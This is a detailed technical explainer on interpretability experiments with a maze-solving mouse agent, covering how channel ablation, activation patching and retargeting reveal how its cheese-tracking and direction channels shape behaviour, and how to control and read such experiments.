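A person looking at a channel can recognize a blurred or shifted patch that a simple formula might miss. But two people may disagree about borderline cases, and there is no explicit threshold that someone else could apply to another network.

As an illustration, a simple score could count how often a channel's highest activation lies at the cheese. Number the rows and columns of the game grid from 0 to 24, starting at the top-left of the image. A cheese in row or column *x* then maps to position

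$$q(x)=\left\lfloor \frac{16\,(x+0.5)}{25}\right\rfloor$$

on the activation grid, where the brackets mean rounding down. Columns 20 and 21 both map to 13. Column 12, in the middle, falls exactly on the boundary between positions 7 and 8, so it makes sense to accept a peak that is one position off. Over *N* placements of the cheese, the score for channel *c* is

$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{n:\ |i_n-q(r_n)|\le 1\ \text{and}\ |j_n-q(x_n)|\le 1\right\}$$

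where $(i_n,j_n)$ is the row and column of the highest activation and the cheese is in row $r_n$ and column $x_n$. A peak at a random position would count as a hit at most 9 times in 256, or about 3.5% of the time.

The mazes need to be large. In a 3 × 3 maze all the squares map to positions 7 and 8, so a channel that always peaked in the centre of the grid would score 100% without responding to the cheese. The score should also use the channel's full activations, not the difference between its activations with and without the cheese. That difference is zero everywhere the cheese can't affect, which would inflate almost any channel's score.

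Repeating the count with the lowest activation would catch channels whose activation drops at the cheese. Moving the mouse while the cheese stays still would identify channels that respond to any small object. The most informative comparison might be with an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If nearly as many of its channels scored highly, the number of cheese-tracking channels would reflect convolution more than what the mouse had learned.

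## Ablating channels and reading the result

Channel 55 tracks the cheese's location, but this affects the mouse's behavior only if later layers use the channel. The simplest test is to remove it. Later layers still take 256 numbers as input in its place, so the experimenter has to choose replacements, and that choice affects the result.

### What to put in the channel's place

Ablating a channel replaces its activations, usually with zeros, an average or a random sample. *A*(*x*) denotes the channel's grid of activations for the maze image *x*.

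| Ablation | What later layers receive | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 at every position | Zero is a neutral value for the channel |
| Mean | The average of *A*(*x*) over a reference set of mazes, position by position | The reference mazes do not favour any answer |
| Random sample (resampling) | *A*(*x*′) for a randomly chosen maze *x*′ | A wrong value is a fair stand-in for a missing one |

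Setting a channel to zero is the easiest ablation to apply. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, in language models, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Channel 55 is usually 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, so zero lies between its two usual values.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat each replacement value as a point on a scale between the values that a component takes on two contrasting inputs. Applied to the position under the cheese in channel 55, the share of the signal that a replacement value *v* removes is

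$$k(v)=\frac{0.6-v}{0.6-(-0.2)}$$

Setting the channel to −0.2, its value away from the cheese, removes all of the extra activation at the cheese. Setting it to zero removes 75% of that extra activation and raises the rest of the grid a quarter of the way towards the value for cheese. The zeroed grid is flat, so it holds no information about where the cheese is, but it differs from the grid for a maze without cheese. This difference can reach later layers only through the residual connection, because the ReLU in the next block turns −0.2 into zero.

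Mean ablation would come closer to "no cheese" here. If the cheese's location varies across the whole grid from one reference maze to the next, each position is usually far from the cheese, and the average activation is close to −0.2 everywhere. If the reference mazes are training mazes, the cheese is always near the top-right, so the average weakly indicates cheese there. An experimenter could then mistake the effect of that signal for the mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner.

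Zero and mean ablation can also give different results because they remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, splits an activation into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Later layers may depend on the average as a constant offset, so a large effect from zeroing does not prove that they use the information in the deviation.

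Replacing a channel's values with a random sample keeps them within their normal range, but it gives the cheese a false location instead of removing the location information. It also typically changes the values √2, or about 1.4, times as much as replacing them with the mean. The difference between two independent samples, each with variance σ², has variance 2σ², whereas a sample's difference from the mean has variance σ². Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, saw the effect of this larger change in a network that classifies photographs. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks they tested, and significantly less in none.

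Resampling one channel can also produce an unnatural combination of activations. If only channel 55's activations come from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, they indicate a different cheese location from the other ten tracking channels, a mismatch that no maze with a single cheese would produce. Resampling is more useful for testing what information a channel carries.

A fourth option is to search for the least harmful constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, argue that an ablation should measure the best performance the model could achieve without the component. They score performance against the full model's outputs. For the mouse, this constant would be the one that best preserves its original action probabilities.

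No ablation method is best in every case. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of networks that score language models' answers, mean ablation gave more variable results than zeroing, so the researchers used zeroing. In a network as small as the mouse's, running two kinds of ablation and reporting both takes little compute.

### Zeroing channel 55

Peli Grietzer ran the first ablation soon after noticing channel 55. He set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes and compared the vector fields before and after. According to Mini and colleagues, this slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese and had no other effect on its behaviour.

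The person who had picked out the channel judged the result by eye. The team did not publish the size of the effect or the number of mazes that showed it. The finding that nothing else changed is less certain than the effect itself, because small changes spread over many squares are hard to see in a field of arrows.

Neither the paper nor the posts by Mini and colleagues report numerical results for zero-ablating or mean-ablating all eleven cheese-tracking channels. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* describes their experiments as ablating the cheese channels to retarget the mouse, but those experiments wrote new values into the channels. The closest figure for channel 55 is in a footnote on resampling. Replacing the channel's activations with those from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the action probabilities by 0.31% on average, compared with 0.06% for channel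 52, which the team chose at random.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. An experimenter could replace all eleven channels with their values from the same maze without cheese, which removes the information about the cheese but keeps the information about the walls. The change in the probability that the mouse moves toward the cheese at the decision square would then show how much its cheese-seeking depends on these channels.

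### Betley's study of the last convolutional layer

Jan Betley's 2023 study of the same network includes a numerical ablation in the last convolutional layer. Betley wanted to know why the mouse sometimes chooses the corner over the cheese, and he started with two mazes that differ by a single wall. The path to the cheese begins with a move up in one maze and a move right in the other. A part of the network with the same activations in both mazes cannot distinguish the two moves, so he looked for parts where the activations differ a lot.

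One of these was channel 121. Betley added up its activations over the grid for the two mazes and for rotated copies of them. Two of the eight totals were above 35, and the rest were at most 10.4. The total was high when the path to the cheese led up. He used totals because the only spatial pattern he found was high values around the mouse.

He then tried 2,000 random 25 × 25 mazes, half with the cheese inside the 5 × 5 training region and half with it outside. When the cheese was inside the region, a total above 30 meant that the way to it was almost certainly up. When the cheese was outside, the same total predicted its direction much less reliably, but the mouse still went up at decision squares about 95% of the time.

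Channel 73 behaves almost identically for moves to the right. Betley looked at decision squares where its total was above 30:

| Location of the cheese | Mouse goes right | Path to cheese leads right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 98% |
| Outside the training region | 98% | 33% |

The channel has the same relation to the action in both rows, but its relation to the cheese differs. When the cheese was outside the region, the move to the right usually led to the top-right corner rather than to the cheese. Betley cautions that the comparison for channel 121 probably exaggerates the contrast, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is inside the region. The same caution applies to channel 73.

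Betley interpreted the ten channels with the largest differences between his original mazes in a similar way. Some correspond to a single direction, such as 112 (left) and 123 (down). Others correspond to two, such as channel 21, which is high when the mouse should go down or left. He checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. Channel numbers restart in each layer, so channel 7 on his list is a different channel from the cheese-tracking channel 7.

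### Removing "go up" helps the mouse find cheese

To test whether channel 121 makes the mouse go up, Betley placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up to get there, so he predicted that zeroing the channel would help the mouse find the cheese. This is a stricter test than predicting worse performance, since almost any damage to a network can make it perform worse.

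Betley ran the original and edited policies in 1,000 mazes of size 15 × 15. He chose that size because the mouse hardly ever reaches cheese in the bottom-right corner of a 25 × 25 maze.

| | Original found cheese | Original did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited policy found cheese** | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| **Edited policy did not** | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Both policies found the cheese in 36.6% of the mazes, only the original did in 3.5%, and only the edited one did in 15.7%. The edit therefore raised the success rate from 40.1% to 52.3%, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. The four printed percentages add up to 98.0%, and Betley does not explain the missing 2%. Even if the original policy had found the cheese in every missing maze and the edited one in none, the net gain would still be 10.2 points.

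If the edit had no effect, chance switches from success to failure and from failure to success should be about equally common. If the percentages refer to all 1,000 mazes, the edit gained 157 and lost 35. McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, divides the difference by the spread expected from chance alone:

$$z=\frac{157-35}{\sqrt{157+35}}\approx 8.8$$

A value above 2 would already be unusual, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The experiment is good evidence that high values in channel 121 push the mouse upwards.

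It also shows why cheese-finding alone is a poor guide to what a channel represents. With the cheese at the top of the maze, zeroing channel 121 could well have made the mouse find it less often, and an experimenter who tested only such mazes might have called 121 a cheese channel. Ablating a channel that represents the cheese's location should weaken the turn towards the cheese whichever way it lies, while ablating one that represents "go up" should weaken upward moves wherever they lead, including towards the corner. Testing with the cheese in several directions and recording all the action probabilities would distinguish the two kinds of channel.

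Betley hypothesizes that many components each push for a particular action and the final layers add up the pushes. Some pushes favour the path to the cheese and others the path to the corner, and the mouse takes the path with the stronger total push. On this view, explaining the mouse's misgeneralization means explaining why direction channels become active for the path to the corner. Channel 55 would be one of the upstream inputs that determine which direction channels become active.

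### Why a weak effect can be misleading

Betley also zeroed sixteen channels at once, choosing those that seemed most important in his original pair of mazes. The vector field changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. He concluded that the information is spread over many channels.

The same could be true of channel 55. Suppose eleven channels contribute equally to the mouse's preference for the cheese over the corner at a decision square, and that the probability of choosing the cheese is

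$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=11\times 0.2=2.2$$

With all eleven channels, *p* is 0.90. Removing any one lowers *z* to 2.0 and *p* to 0.88, a change that someone looking at arrows might well call subtle. Removing all eleven lowers *p* to 0.50. The eleven single effects add up to a drop of about 21 percentage points, but the actual drop is 40. The channels can therefore be important as a group even if removing one has a weak effect.

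In real networks, the effect of removing several parts together can differ even more from the sum of their separate effects. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from their image classifiers, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone.

Other components can also compensate for the ablated ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence where John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model choose "Mary" over "John". Removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together.

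They find backups by ablating twice. They measure the effect of removing a candidate from the intact model, then remove the known components and measure the candidate's effect again. Backups are the candidates whose effect grows. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. In the maze network, an experimenter could look for cheese-seeking mechanisms beyond the eleven cheese-tracking channels by removing those channels and then testing the other 117 one by one.

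Researchers disagree about what backup components do before the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the main components fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups already counteract the main component in the intact model, so ablating it only removes what they were counteracting. Ahmad's group varied the strength of the main component's signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. On either account, ablating one component can make it look less important than it is.

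### Effects that come from the edit itself

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Betley notes that zeroing suits channels such as 121 and 21, whose normal values are often close to zero, but that channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55. Setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never normally occurs, so he considers his test of sixteen channels poor. The changes in the vector field in that test could come partly from the missing information and partly from the abnormal values.

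*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit push activations outside the range a network normally produces. It is easy to plot a channel's usual values before ablating it, and if zero is outside their range, their mean is a better replacement.

An edit can do damage just by being large, even if it stays within the normal range. To measure this, Kousar and Zia compared each mean ablation with a control that added the same numbers to the network but shuffled which channel received which. In the smallest of their three main models, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled ones did nearly as much damage. Most of the apparent importance of a single block came from where the edit entered the network. The control did detect meaningful content in another image model, where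 some real ablations were up to 4.2 points worse than their shuffled versions.

For channel 55, the equivalent control would add the same grid of changes to a randomly chosen channel. Grietzer's ablation had no such control, and Betley compared his edited policy only with the original. Still, both results are more specific than a general loss of accuracy. Grietzer saw little change except in cheese-seeking, and Betley correctly predicted an improvement, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

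An experimenter can also reverse the test by keeping the component and removing the alternatives. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) does this with another convolutional maze agent, whose final layer contains many directions that influence its actions. The agent could still solve mazes with only the strongest direction left, so that direction is enough. Removing only that direction could not have shown this if the others had compensated. Keeping only the mouse's eleven cheese-tracking channels would not be a fair test, because the mouse also needs information about the walls. A fairer test would replace the values in the other 117 channels with those from the same maze without cheese, and check whether the mouse still turns towards the cheese.

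## Patching in activations from another maze

Ablating a channel can show that later layers use it, but not which information they take from it. To test whether the eleven cheese-tracking channels pass on only the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes, some with the cheese in the same place and some with it elsewhere.

### The hypothesis

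Let *c* be the position of the cheese in the image and *m* everything else, including the walls, the size of the maze and the position of the mouse. *A* stands for the activations of the eleven channels and *B* for those of the other 117. Under the hypothesis, the network computes its action probabilities π as follows:

$$A=f(c),\qquad B=h(c,m),\qquad \pi=g(A,B)$$

Since the eleven channels depend only on *c*, they can affect the action only through the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues derive two predictions:

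- **Same cheese:** Activations from any maze with the cheese in the same place are identical to the original ones, so swapping them in should change nothing.
- **Moved cheese:** Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese were there.

The moved-cheese prediction also requires that later layers get the cheese's position only from these channels. If *B* also depends on *c*, the eleven channels indicate the new position while others still indicate the old one. The mouse could then respond only partly to the swap, even if the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position.

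The same-cheese test follows the logic of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in 2022. A researcher hypothesizes which features of the input each part of a network depends on. A program then replaces that part's activations with those from a random input that shares these features but may otherwise differ. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The full method works back from the output and makes such replacements throughout the network at once, whereas Mini and colleagues made them at a single layer.

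Redwood Research scores a hypothesis by how much of the network's performance remains after patching. In a small language model, a simple explanation of how the model continues repeated sequences recovered 35% of the performance, and a more detailed one recovered 86%. A team member later commented that they didn't really know what such numbers mean, or how complete an explanation must be to be useful.

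Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should preserve behaviour. The moved-cheese test instead uses a replacement that should change behaviour in a specific way, which researchers often call an interchange intervention. Geiger (2025) places both within causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one.

### The procedure

It helps to call the maze the mouse is in the target and the maze that supplies the activations the donor. The experiment then has five steps:

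1. Place the mouse on every open square of the target and record the action probabilities.
2. Generate one donor with the cheese at the same position in the image, and another from a random seed with no restriction on the cheese.
3. Run the network on each donor and store the activations of the eleven channels.
4. Place the mouse on every open square of the target again, overwrite the eleven channels with a donor's activations, and run the remaining layers.
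5. Compare the new action probabilities with the original ones, separately for each donor.

In the original post, Mini and colleagues describe taking all eleven channels from one donor. The paper's appendix lists donor generation under "for each channel", which could mean that each channel has its own donor. With eleven random donors, the channels would indicate up to eleven different cheese positions, and the mouse would have no single false target to pursue. The swap would still test whether the channels matter, but it would be a poor test of the moved-cheese prediction.

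The post also describes storing the donor maze's activations once and reusing them for every position of the mouse in the target maze. The donor's mouse therefore stays in one place, presumably its starting corner.

### The results

Mini and colleagues counted how often a swap changed the most likely action at decision squares, and averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares. They also computed this average for eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117, and compared channel 55 with the randomly chosen channel 52.

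| Measure and channels | Different cheese position | Same cheese position | Ratio | Reduction from matching the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision squares, eleven tracking channels | 40% | 11% | 3.6 | 73% |
| All squares, eleven tracking channels | 1.26% | 0.88% | 1.4 | 30% |
| All squares, eleven random channels | 0.54% | 0.60% | 0.9 | −11% |
| All squares, channel 55 | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.7 | 42% |
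| All squares, channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1.0 | 0% |

The decision-square figures come from 200 mazes, and the averages for groups of eleven come from 30 mazes. The last column is one minus the ratio of the same-cheese figure to the different-cheese figure. It would be 100% if the channels carried only the cheese's position, and about 0% if the cheese's position did not affect them.

The 29-point gap at decision squares is too large to be chance, since with 200 mazes each percentage has a standard error of at most 3.5 points. The averages over all squares are less certain, because they come from 30 mazes and the team didn't report their spread. Individual mazes can differ widely from the average. In one maze from the post, a same-cheese swap changed the action probabilities by 0.2% and a different-cheese swap changed them by 1.3%, or 6.5 times as much, although the team noted that another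 same-cheese swap in that maze gave a higher figure.

All these numbers also depend on how the experimenter samples the donors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the general point that a patching score is an average over a chosen population of interventions. The 40% would probably be lower if most donors had the cheese close to its position in the target.

### Why the two measures differ

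Matching the cheese's position removes 73% of the changed decisions but only 30% of the average change in probabilities. The two results are compatible, because a changed decision at one square adds very little to an average over the whole maze.

Suppose a maze has 100 open squares and the extra 29% of changed decisions are all complete reversals, with a total variation distance of 1. They add

$$\frac{0.29\times 1}{100}=0.29\%$$

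to the average, or 0.12% if the team averaged over the five actions. The observed gap between the two kinds of swap is 0.38 percentage points.

Using probabilities makes the difference larger. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same change in a network's raw output scores can change a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. In a corridor where the mouse moves forward with probability 0.99, lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces the probability to 0.973. At an evenly balanced decision square, the same change reduces it from 0.5 to 0.27, a drop about fourteen times as large. Most squares in a maze offer no real choice, so the average is mostly over squares where even a large change in the scores has little effect on the probabilities.

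Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the difference between the scores of two answers the most. For the mouse, the equivalent at a decision square is

$$L=\log\frac{\pi(\text{towards cheese})}{\pi(\text{towards corner})}$$

This measure has no threshold, and it shows the direction of a change. It can still mislead, because an edit that merely damages the network may push all the probabilities closer together, which would move *L* towards zero. The two probabilities should therefore be reported as well. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise found that the choice of measure could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a language model matter.

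Counting changed decisions suits this experiment better than it suits a search for channels. Heimersheim and Nanda accept yes-or-no measures for confirming a hypothesis, when the experimenter patches a whole set of components together and expects a clear answer. But Mini and colleagues did not publish the count for random channels, so it is unclear whether 11% is unusual for a swap of eleven channels.

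### Does the mouse go to the new position?

A changed decision could mean that the mouse is now heading for the donor's cheese, that it has stopped pursuing its own cheese, or that the swap has confused it. The 40% figure doesn't separate these cases. Even a fully successful swap would change fewer than 100% of decisions, because the old and new cheese positions often require the same move and the mouse ignores some cheese.

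The paper's appendix shows the mouse's behaviour in three mazes of each size, with the donor cheese in the top-right or bottom-right corner. When the donor cheese was in the bottom-right, the mouse usually headed for the top-right. Mini and colleagues point out that the unedited mouse also tends to ignore cheese far from the top-right, so a mouse responding to cheese in the bottom-right corner should behave this way.

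But these two corners are a weak test because the mouse goes to the top-right out of habit, so a swap that only removed the cheese signal would often produce the same route for either donor. A better donor would have its cheese near the top-right but down a side branch, where the mouse would often go to reach cheese but would not go out of habit.

The experimenter could also measure how closely the swap imitates real cheese at the new position. The donor would be the target maze itself with the cheese moved, and the mouse would stand on the same square in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, discusses a score for how much of one run's behaviour a patch restores in another. Applied to the log-odds *L* for a pair of moves, it would be

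$$\rho=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{donor}}-L_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 1 means swapping the eleven channels has the same effect as moving the cheese, and 0 means the swap has no effect. The score is useful only where moving the real cheese changes *L* noticeably, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

### Why same-cheese swaps still have an effect

If the hypothesis is right, patching in activations from another maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. In the experiment, this changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, more than the 0.60% for random channels. The hypothesis implies nothing about the effect of patching random channels.

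Comparing single channels supports the team's suspicion that they had picked unusually influential ones. When the cheese is in a different position in the other maze, swapping channel 55 has about five times the effect of swapping channel 52.

Influence can explain why the tracking channels score higher than random ones, but not why they score above zero. To a first approximation, a swap changes the action probabilities by

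$$\Delta\pi\approx w\,\Delta A$$

where Δ*A* is the change in the channel's activations and *w* is the channel's influence. If the activations depend only on the cheese's position, Δ*A* is zero in a same-cheese swap, and Δπ is zero however large *w* is. The 0.88% therefore means that the channels also vary with something else, and that their influence makes this variation matter.

Correcting for influence gives more support to a weaker form of the hypothesis. Swaps into random channels have almost the same effect whether or not the donor maze's cheese is in the same place. If the tracking channels were more influential but just as insensitive to the cheese's position, a same-cheese swap should change the probabilities by about 1.26%, as a different-cheese swap does. It changes them by only 0.88%. The tracking channels therefore carry more information about the cheese's position than typical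 channels do, but they also carry other information. Mini and colleagues accept this in the main text, where they conclude from the 11% that the channels weakly affect behaviour through other factors.

There are several plausible sources for this other variation:

- **Walls near the cheese.** These can alter the shape of the patch of high values.
- **Activations away from the cheese.** In channel 55 these are mostly negative, so they reach later layers only through the residual connection.
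- **The mouse.** If a channel responds slightly to the mouse, the stored activations indicate the wrong mouse position on nearly every square of the target.

Mini and colleagues take the small effect of same-cheese swaps as evidence that channel 55's negative values hardly matter. This is reasonable, but the effect for channel 55 alone is 0.18%, three times that for channel 52, so the values away from the cheese could still have some influence.

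Path patching could test this directly. It replaces the activations that one later component receives and leaves the originals in place for all the others. An experimenter could replace the channels along the residual connection but not in the input to the next block's convolutions, and then do the reverse. If the negative values matter, replacing them along the residual connection alone should change the mouse's behaviour.

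A mismatch between the eleven channels and the other 117 could enlarge any of these effects. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point √2 *r* from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal on its own. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways the network does not normally use. In the maze network, the mismatch should be greatest in different-cheese swaps, so some of the 1.26% may reflect conflicting signals about the cheese.

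### Stricter controls

The random channels rule out one alternative explanation, that same-cheese swaps are milder because the donor and target mazes resemble each other in other ways. They may do so because, for instance, cheese can be near the edge of the image only in a large maze. But if general resemblance made the swaps milder, swapping random channels should also have a somewhat milder effect when the cheese matches, and their figure is slightly higher in that case.

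They do not control for influence. To do so, an experimenter could measure the effect of swapping each of the other 117 channels, then choose eleven whose combined effect is close to 1.26%. The comparison should then use new mazes, because channels that score high in one set of mazes do so partly by chance. If the matched channels also changed the probabilities by about 1.26% in same-cheese swaps, the 0.88% for the tracking channels would be evidence of specialization. If no eleven other channels had a large enough combined effect, the experimenter could still compare the percentage reductions.

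One matched group would not be enough, since another might give a different answer. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared a predicted interaction between parts of a language model with 200 random directions from the same run. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched two components together as when they patched them separately. Some random directions also came close to a factor of ten, so they checked whether the prediction beat 95% of the random directions, which it did in 180 runs. In the maze network, 200 random groups of eleven channels would similarly show how unusual a 30% reduction is.

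The size of the edit can be matched too. A channel whose activations vary a lot from maze to maze changes more when patched, which could make it look more influential than it is. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026), a study of language models, made the edits in different domains equally large before comparing them, and the pooled effect remained positive in all three main models.

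It would also help to change fewer things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study. This is hard to arrange in ordinary text but easy in a maze editor:

| Donor | What differs from the target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same maze and cheese, mouse moved | Mouse | No change |
| Different maze, same cheese position | Walls, size, colours, mouse | No change |
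| Same maze and mouse, cheese moved | Cheese | As if the cheese had moved |
| Random maze | Usually everything | As if the cheese had moved |

Mini and colleagues used the second and fourth of these donors. Moving only the mouse would show how much of the 0.88% comes from its position, and moving only the cheese would remove the effect of unrelated walls from the 1.26%.

Even with these controls, matched mazes share some properties besides the cheese's position. The cheese always sits on open floor, so every same-cheese donor has open floor at that spot, and a channel that responded to floor there could pass part of the test. Redwood Research list this among the limits of causal scrubbing, which cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. Moving the cheese within one maze would separate the two, because the floor stays the same.

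*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found that a false hypothesis can pass when swaps improve performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. This failure is less of a concern here because Mini and colleagues counted changes of any kind, which cannot cancel out.

### Swapping channels one at a time

The figures for channels 55 and 52 come from swapping each channel on its own, so they may not hold when other channels change as well. Kadu and colleagues show why single swaps cannot settle this. Let *a* and *b* summarize the activations of two components, with original values $a_0$ and $b_0$. In general, changing an earlier component also changes a later one, but the cheese-tracking channels are side by side in one layer, so swapping one leaves the rest as they were. Single swaps therefore only reach states where either $a=a_0$ or $b=b_0$. Any influence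 on the action of the form

$$(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$$

is zero in all of them, and becomes visible only when both channels change.

Four runs are enough to look for such an interaction between channel 55 and the other ten tracking channels: one with no swap, one with only channel 55 swapped, one with only the other ten swapped, and one with all eleven swapped. With the log-odds *L* at the decision square as the measure, the interaction is

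$$I=(L_{\text{all}}-L_{\text{ten}})-(L_{55}-L_{\text{none}})$$

If *I* is close to zero, channel 55 has about the same effect whether or not the other channels indicate the same cheese position. Kadu and colleagues ran a similar test on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing one head altered the other's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. That result may not hold for the mouse, because its tracking channels carry overlapping information about a single cheese. Changing channel 55 may therefore have little effect while the other ten still indicate the original position.

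## Writing a new target into the channels

Activations copied from another maze also contain some information about that maze's walls and mouse. An experimenter can avoid this by setting the values by hand. Mini and colleagues changed one of the 32,768 activations in the layer they studied, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They call this retargeting.

Retargeting is a stricter test than ablation because the mouse has to show a specific new behaviour. Zeroing channel 55 should make the mouse pursue cheese less, but many kinds of damage to the network could do the same. Writing a high value at one position should bring the mouse to one part of the maze, and moving that value should bring it somewhere else. A 13 × 13 maze has about a hundred open squares, so a damaged network would rarely send the mouse to the experimenter's chosen square by chance.

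The idea came from Alexander Turner, who had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. He didn't record a prediction before trying it.

### The edit, step by step

1. Choose a target square and find its row and column on the 25 × 25 game grid.
2. Convert them to a position on the 16 × 16 activation grid.
3. Run the network on the current image as far as the studied layer.
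4. Set channel 55's activation at that position to +5.5 and leave all the others alone.
5. Run the remaining layers and sample a move.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after every move.

The experimenter has to repeat the edit on every forward pass because the network has no memory, and the mouse would return to its usual behaviour on any pass without it. The edit stays in the same position throughout because the image always shows the whole maze from the same viewpoint. Reaching the target doesn't end the episode, because there is no cheese there, so the experimenter has to record the mouse's arrival separately.

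The conversion between the grids is linear. Take a 13 × 13 maze, which has six squares of padding on each side, and aim for the square in its rightmost column and fifth row from the top. Counting from 0 at the top-left of the game grid, this square is in row 6 + 4 = 10 and column 6 + 12 = 18. Scaling the centre of the square by 16/25 and rounding down gives

$$\left\lfloor\frac{16\times 10.5}{25}\right\rfloor=\lfloor 6.72\rfloor=6,\qquad \left\lfloor\frac{16\times 18.5}{25}\right\rfloor=\lfloor 11.84\rfloor=11$$

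The edit therefore goes in row 6, column 11 of the activation grid. Rows 9 and 10 of the game grid both map to row 6, and columns 17 and 18 both map to column 11, so four squares share this activation. Its centre lies about half a square to the left of the target and a third of a square above it. With this rounding, only 49 of the 625 squares on the game grid map to an activation that no other square shares. Parallel corridors in a maze can be two squares apart, hardly more than the width of one activation, so the edit specifies a small neighbourhood rather than a single square.

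### The strength of the edit

Real cheese produces values of about 0.6 in channel 55, so +5.5 is roughly nine times the normal value. The team used a larger value because it worked better, and chose the strength by hand after trying a range on the maze from seed 0. That maze is also one of the 100 they later used to measure the results, but a single maze can't have changed the averages much.

A bigger concern is that no real cheese produces a value of 5.5. The other ten tracking channels still indicate the real cheese, or no cheese at all, and a very large value in channel 55 may be needed to outweigh them. The experiment shows that later layers can turn a high value at a position into movement towards it, but it is weaker evidence of how much the normal value of 0.6 contributes. Repeating the edit with values from 0.6 upwards, and plotting how often the mouse goes to the target, would show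 whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at values the network never normally reaches.

Another useful control would be to write +5.5 at the same position in a channel that doesn't follow the cheese, such as channel 52, because any large, isolated value might attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues' comparison of the edited mouse with the unedited one doesn't rule this out.

### Comparing four ways to set a target

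In three of the paper's four main example mazes, the mouse goes to the written target and ignores the real cheese. In the fourth, it doesn't go to the target.

For a larger comparison, Mini and colleagues used the mazes from the first 100 seeds, with the cheese removed to reduce variance. They targeted every open square in turn and calculated the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target. They plotted the scores as heatmaps. The scores in the unedited mouse's heatmap all come from one policy, but in the other heatmaps each square has its own edited policy. Those heatmaps therefore show how well the mouse can be steered to each square, not where it would go on any one run.

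| Version | Channels edited | Value written at the target | Average score in 13 × 13 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 | 55 | +5.5 | 0.647 |
| "Effective" channels | 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | +2.3 | Not given |
| All tracking channels | All eleven | +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese at the target | None | None | Not given |

In the team's plot of scores by maze size, the seven "effective" channels score higher than channel 55 alone but lower than all eleven, and real cheese scores highest. The paper has heatmaps but no averages for real cheese and the unedited mouse.

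Without an average for the unedited mouse, 0.647 is hard to interpret, because part of it comes from squares near the mouse's usual route and isn't due to channel 55. The difference between the two edits is easier to interpret. Editing all eleven channels closes about a seventh of the gap between 0.647 and a perfect score of 1.

That difference may also be imprecise. Mazes come in twelve odd sizes, so if these are equally common, only about eight of the 100 mazes are 13 × 13. Each has many target squares, but squares in the same maze share most of their paths, so their scores are far from independent. The consistent order of the edits across maze sizes is better evidence than the 13 × 13 averages alone.

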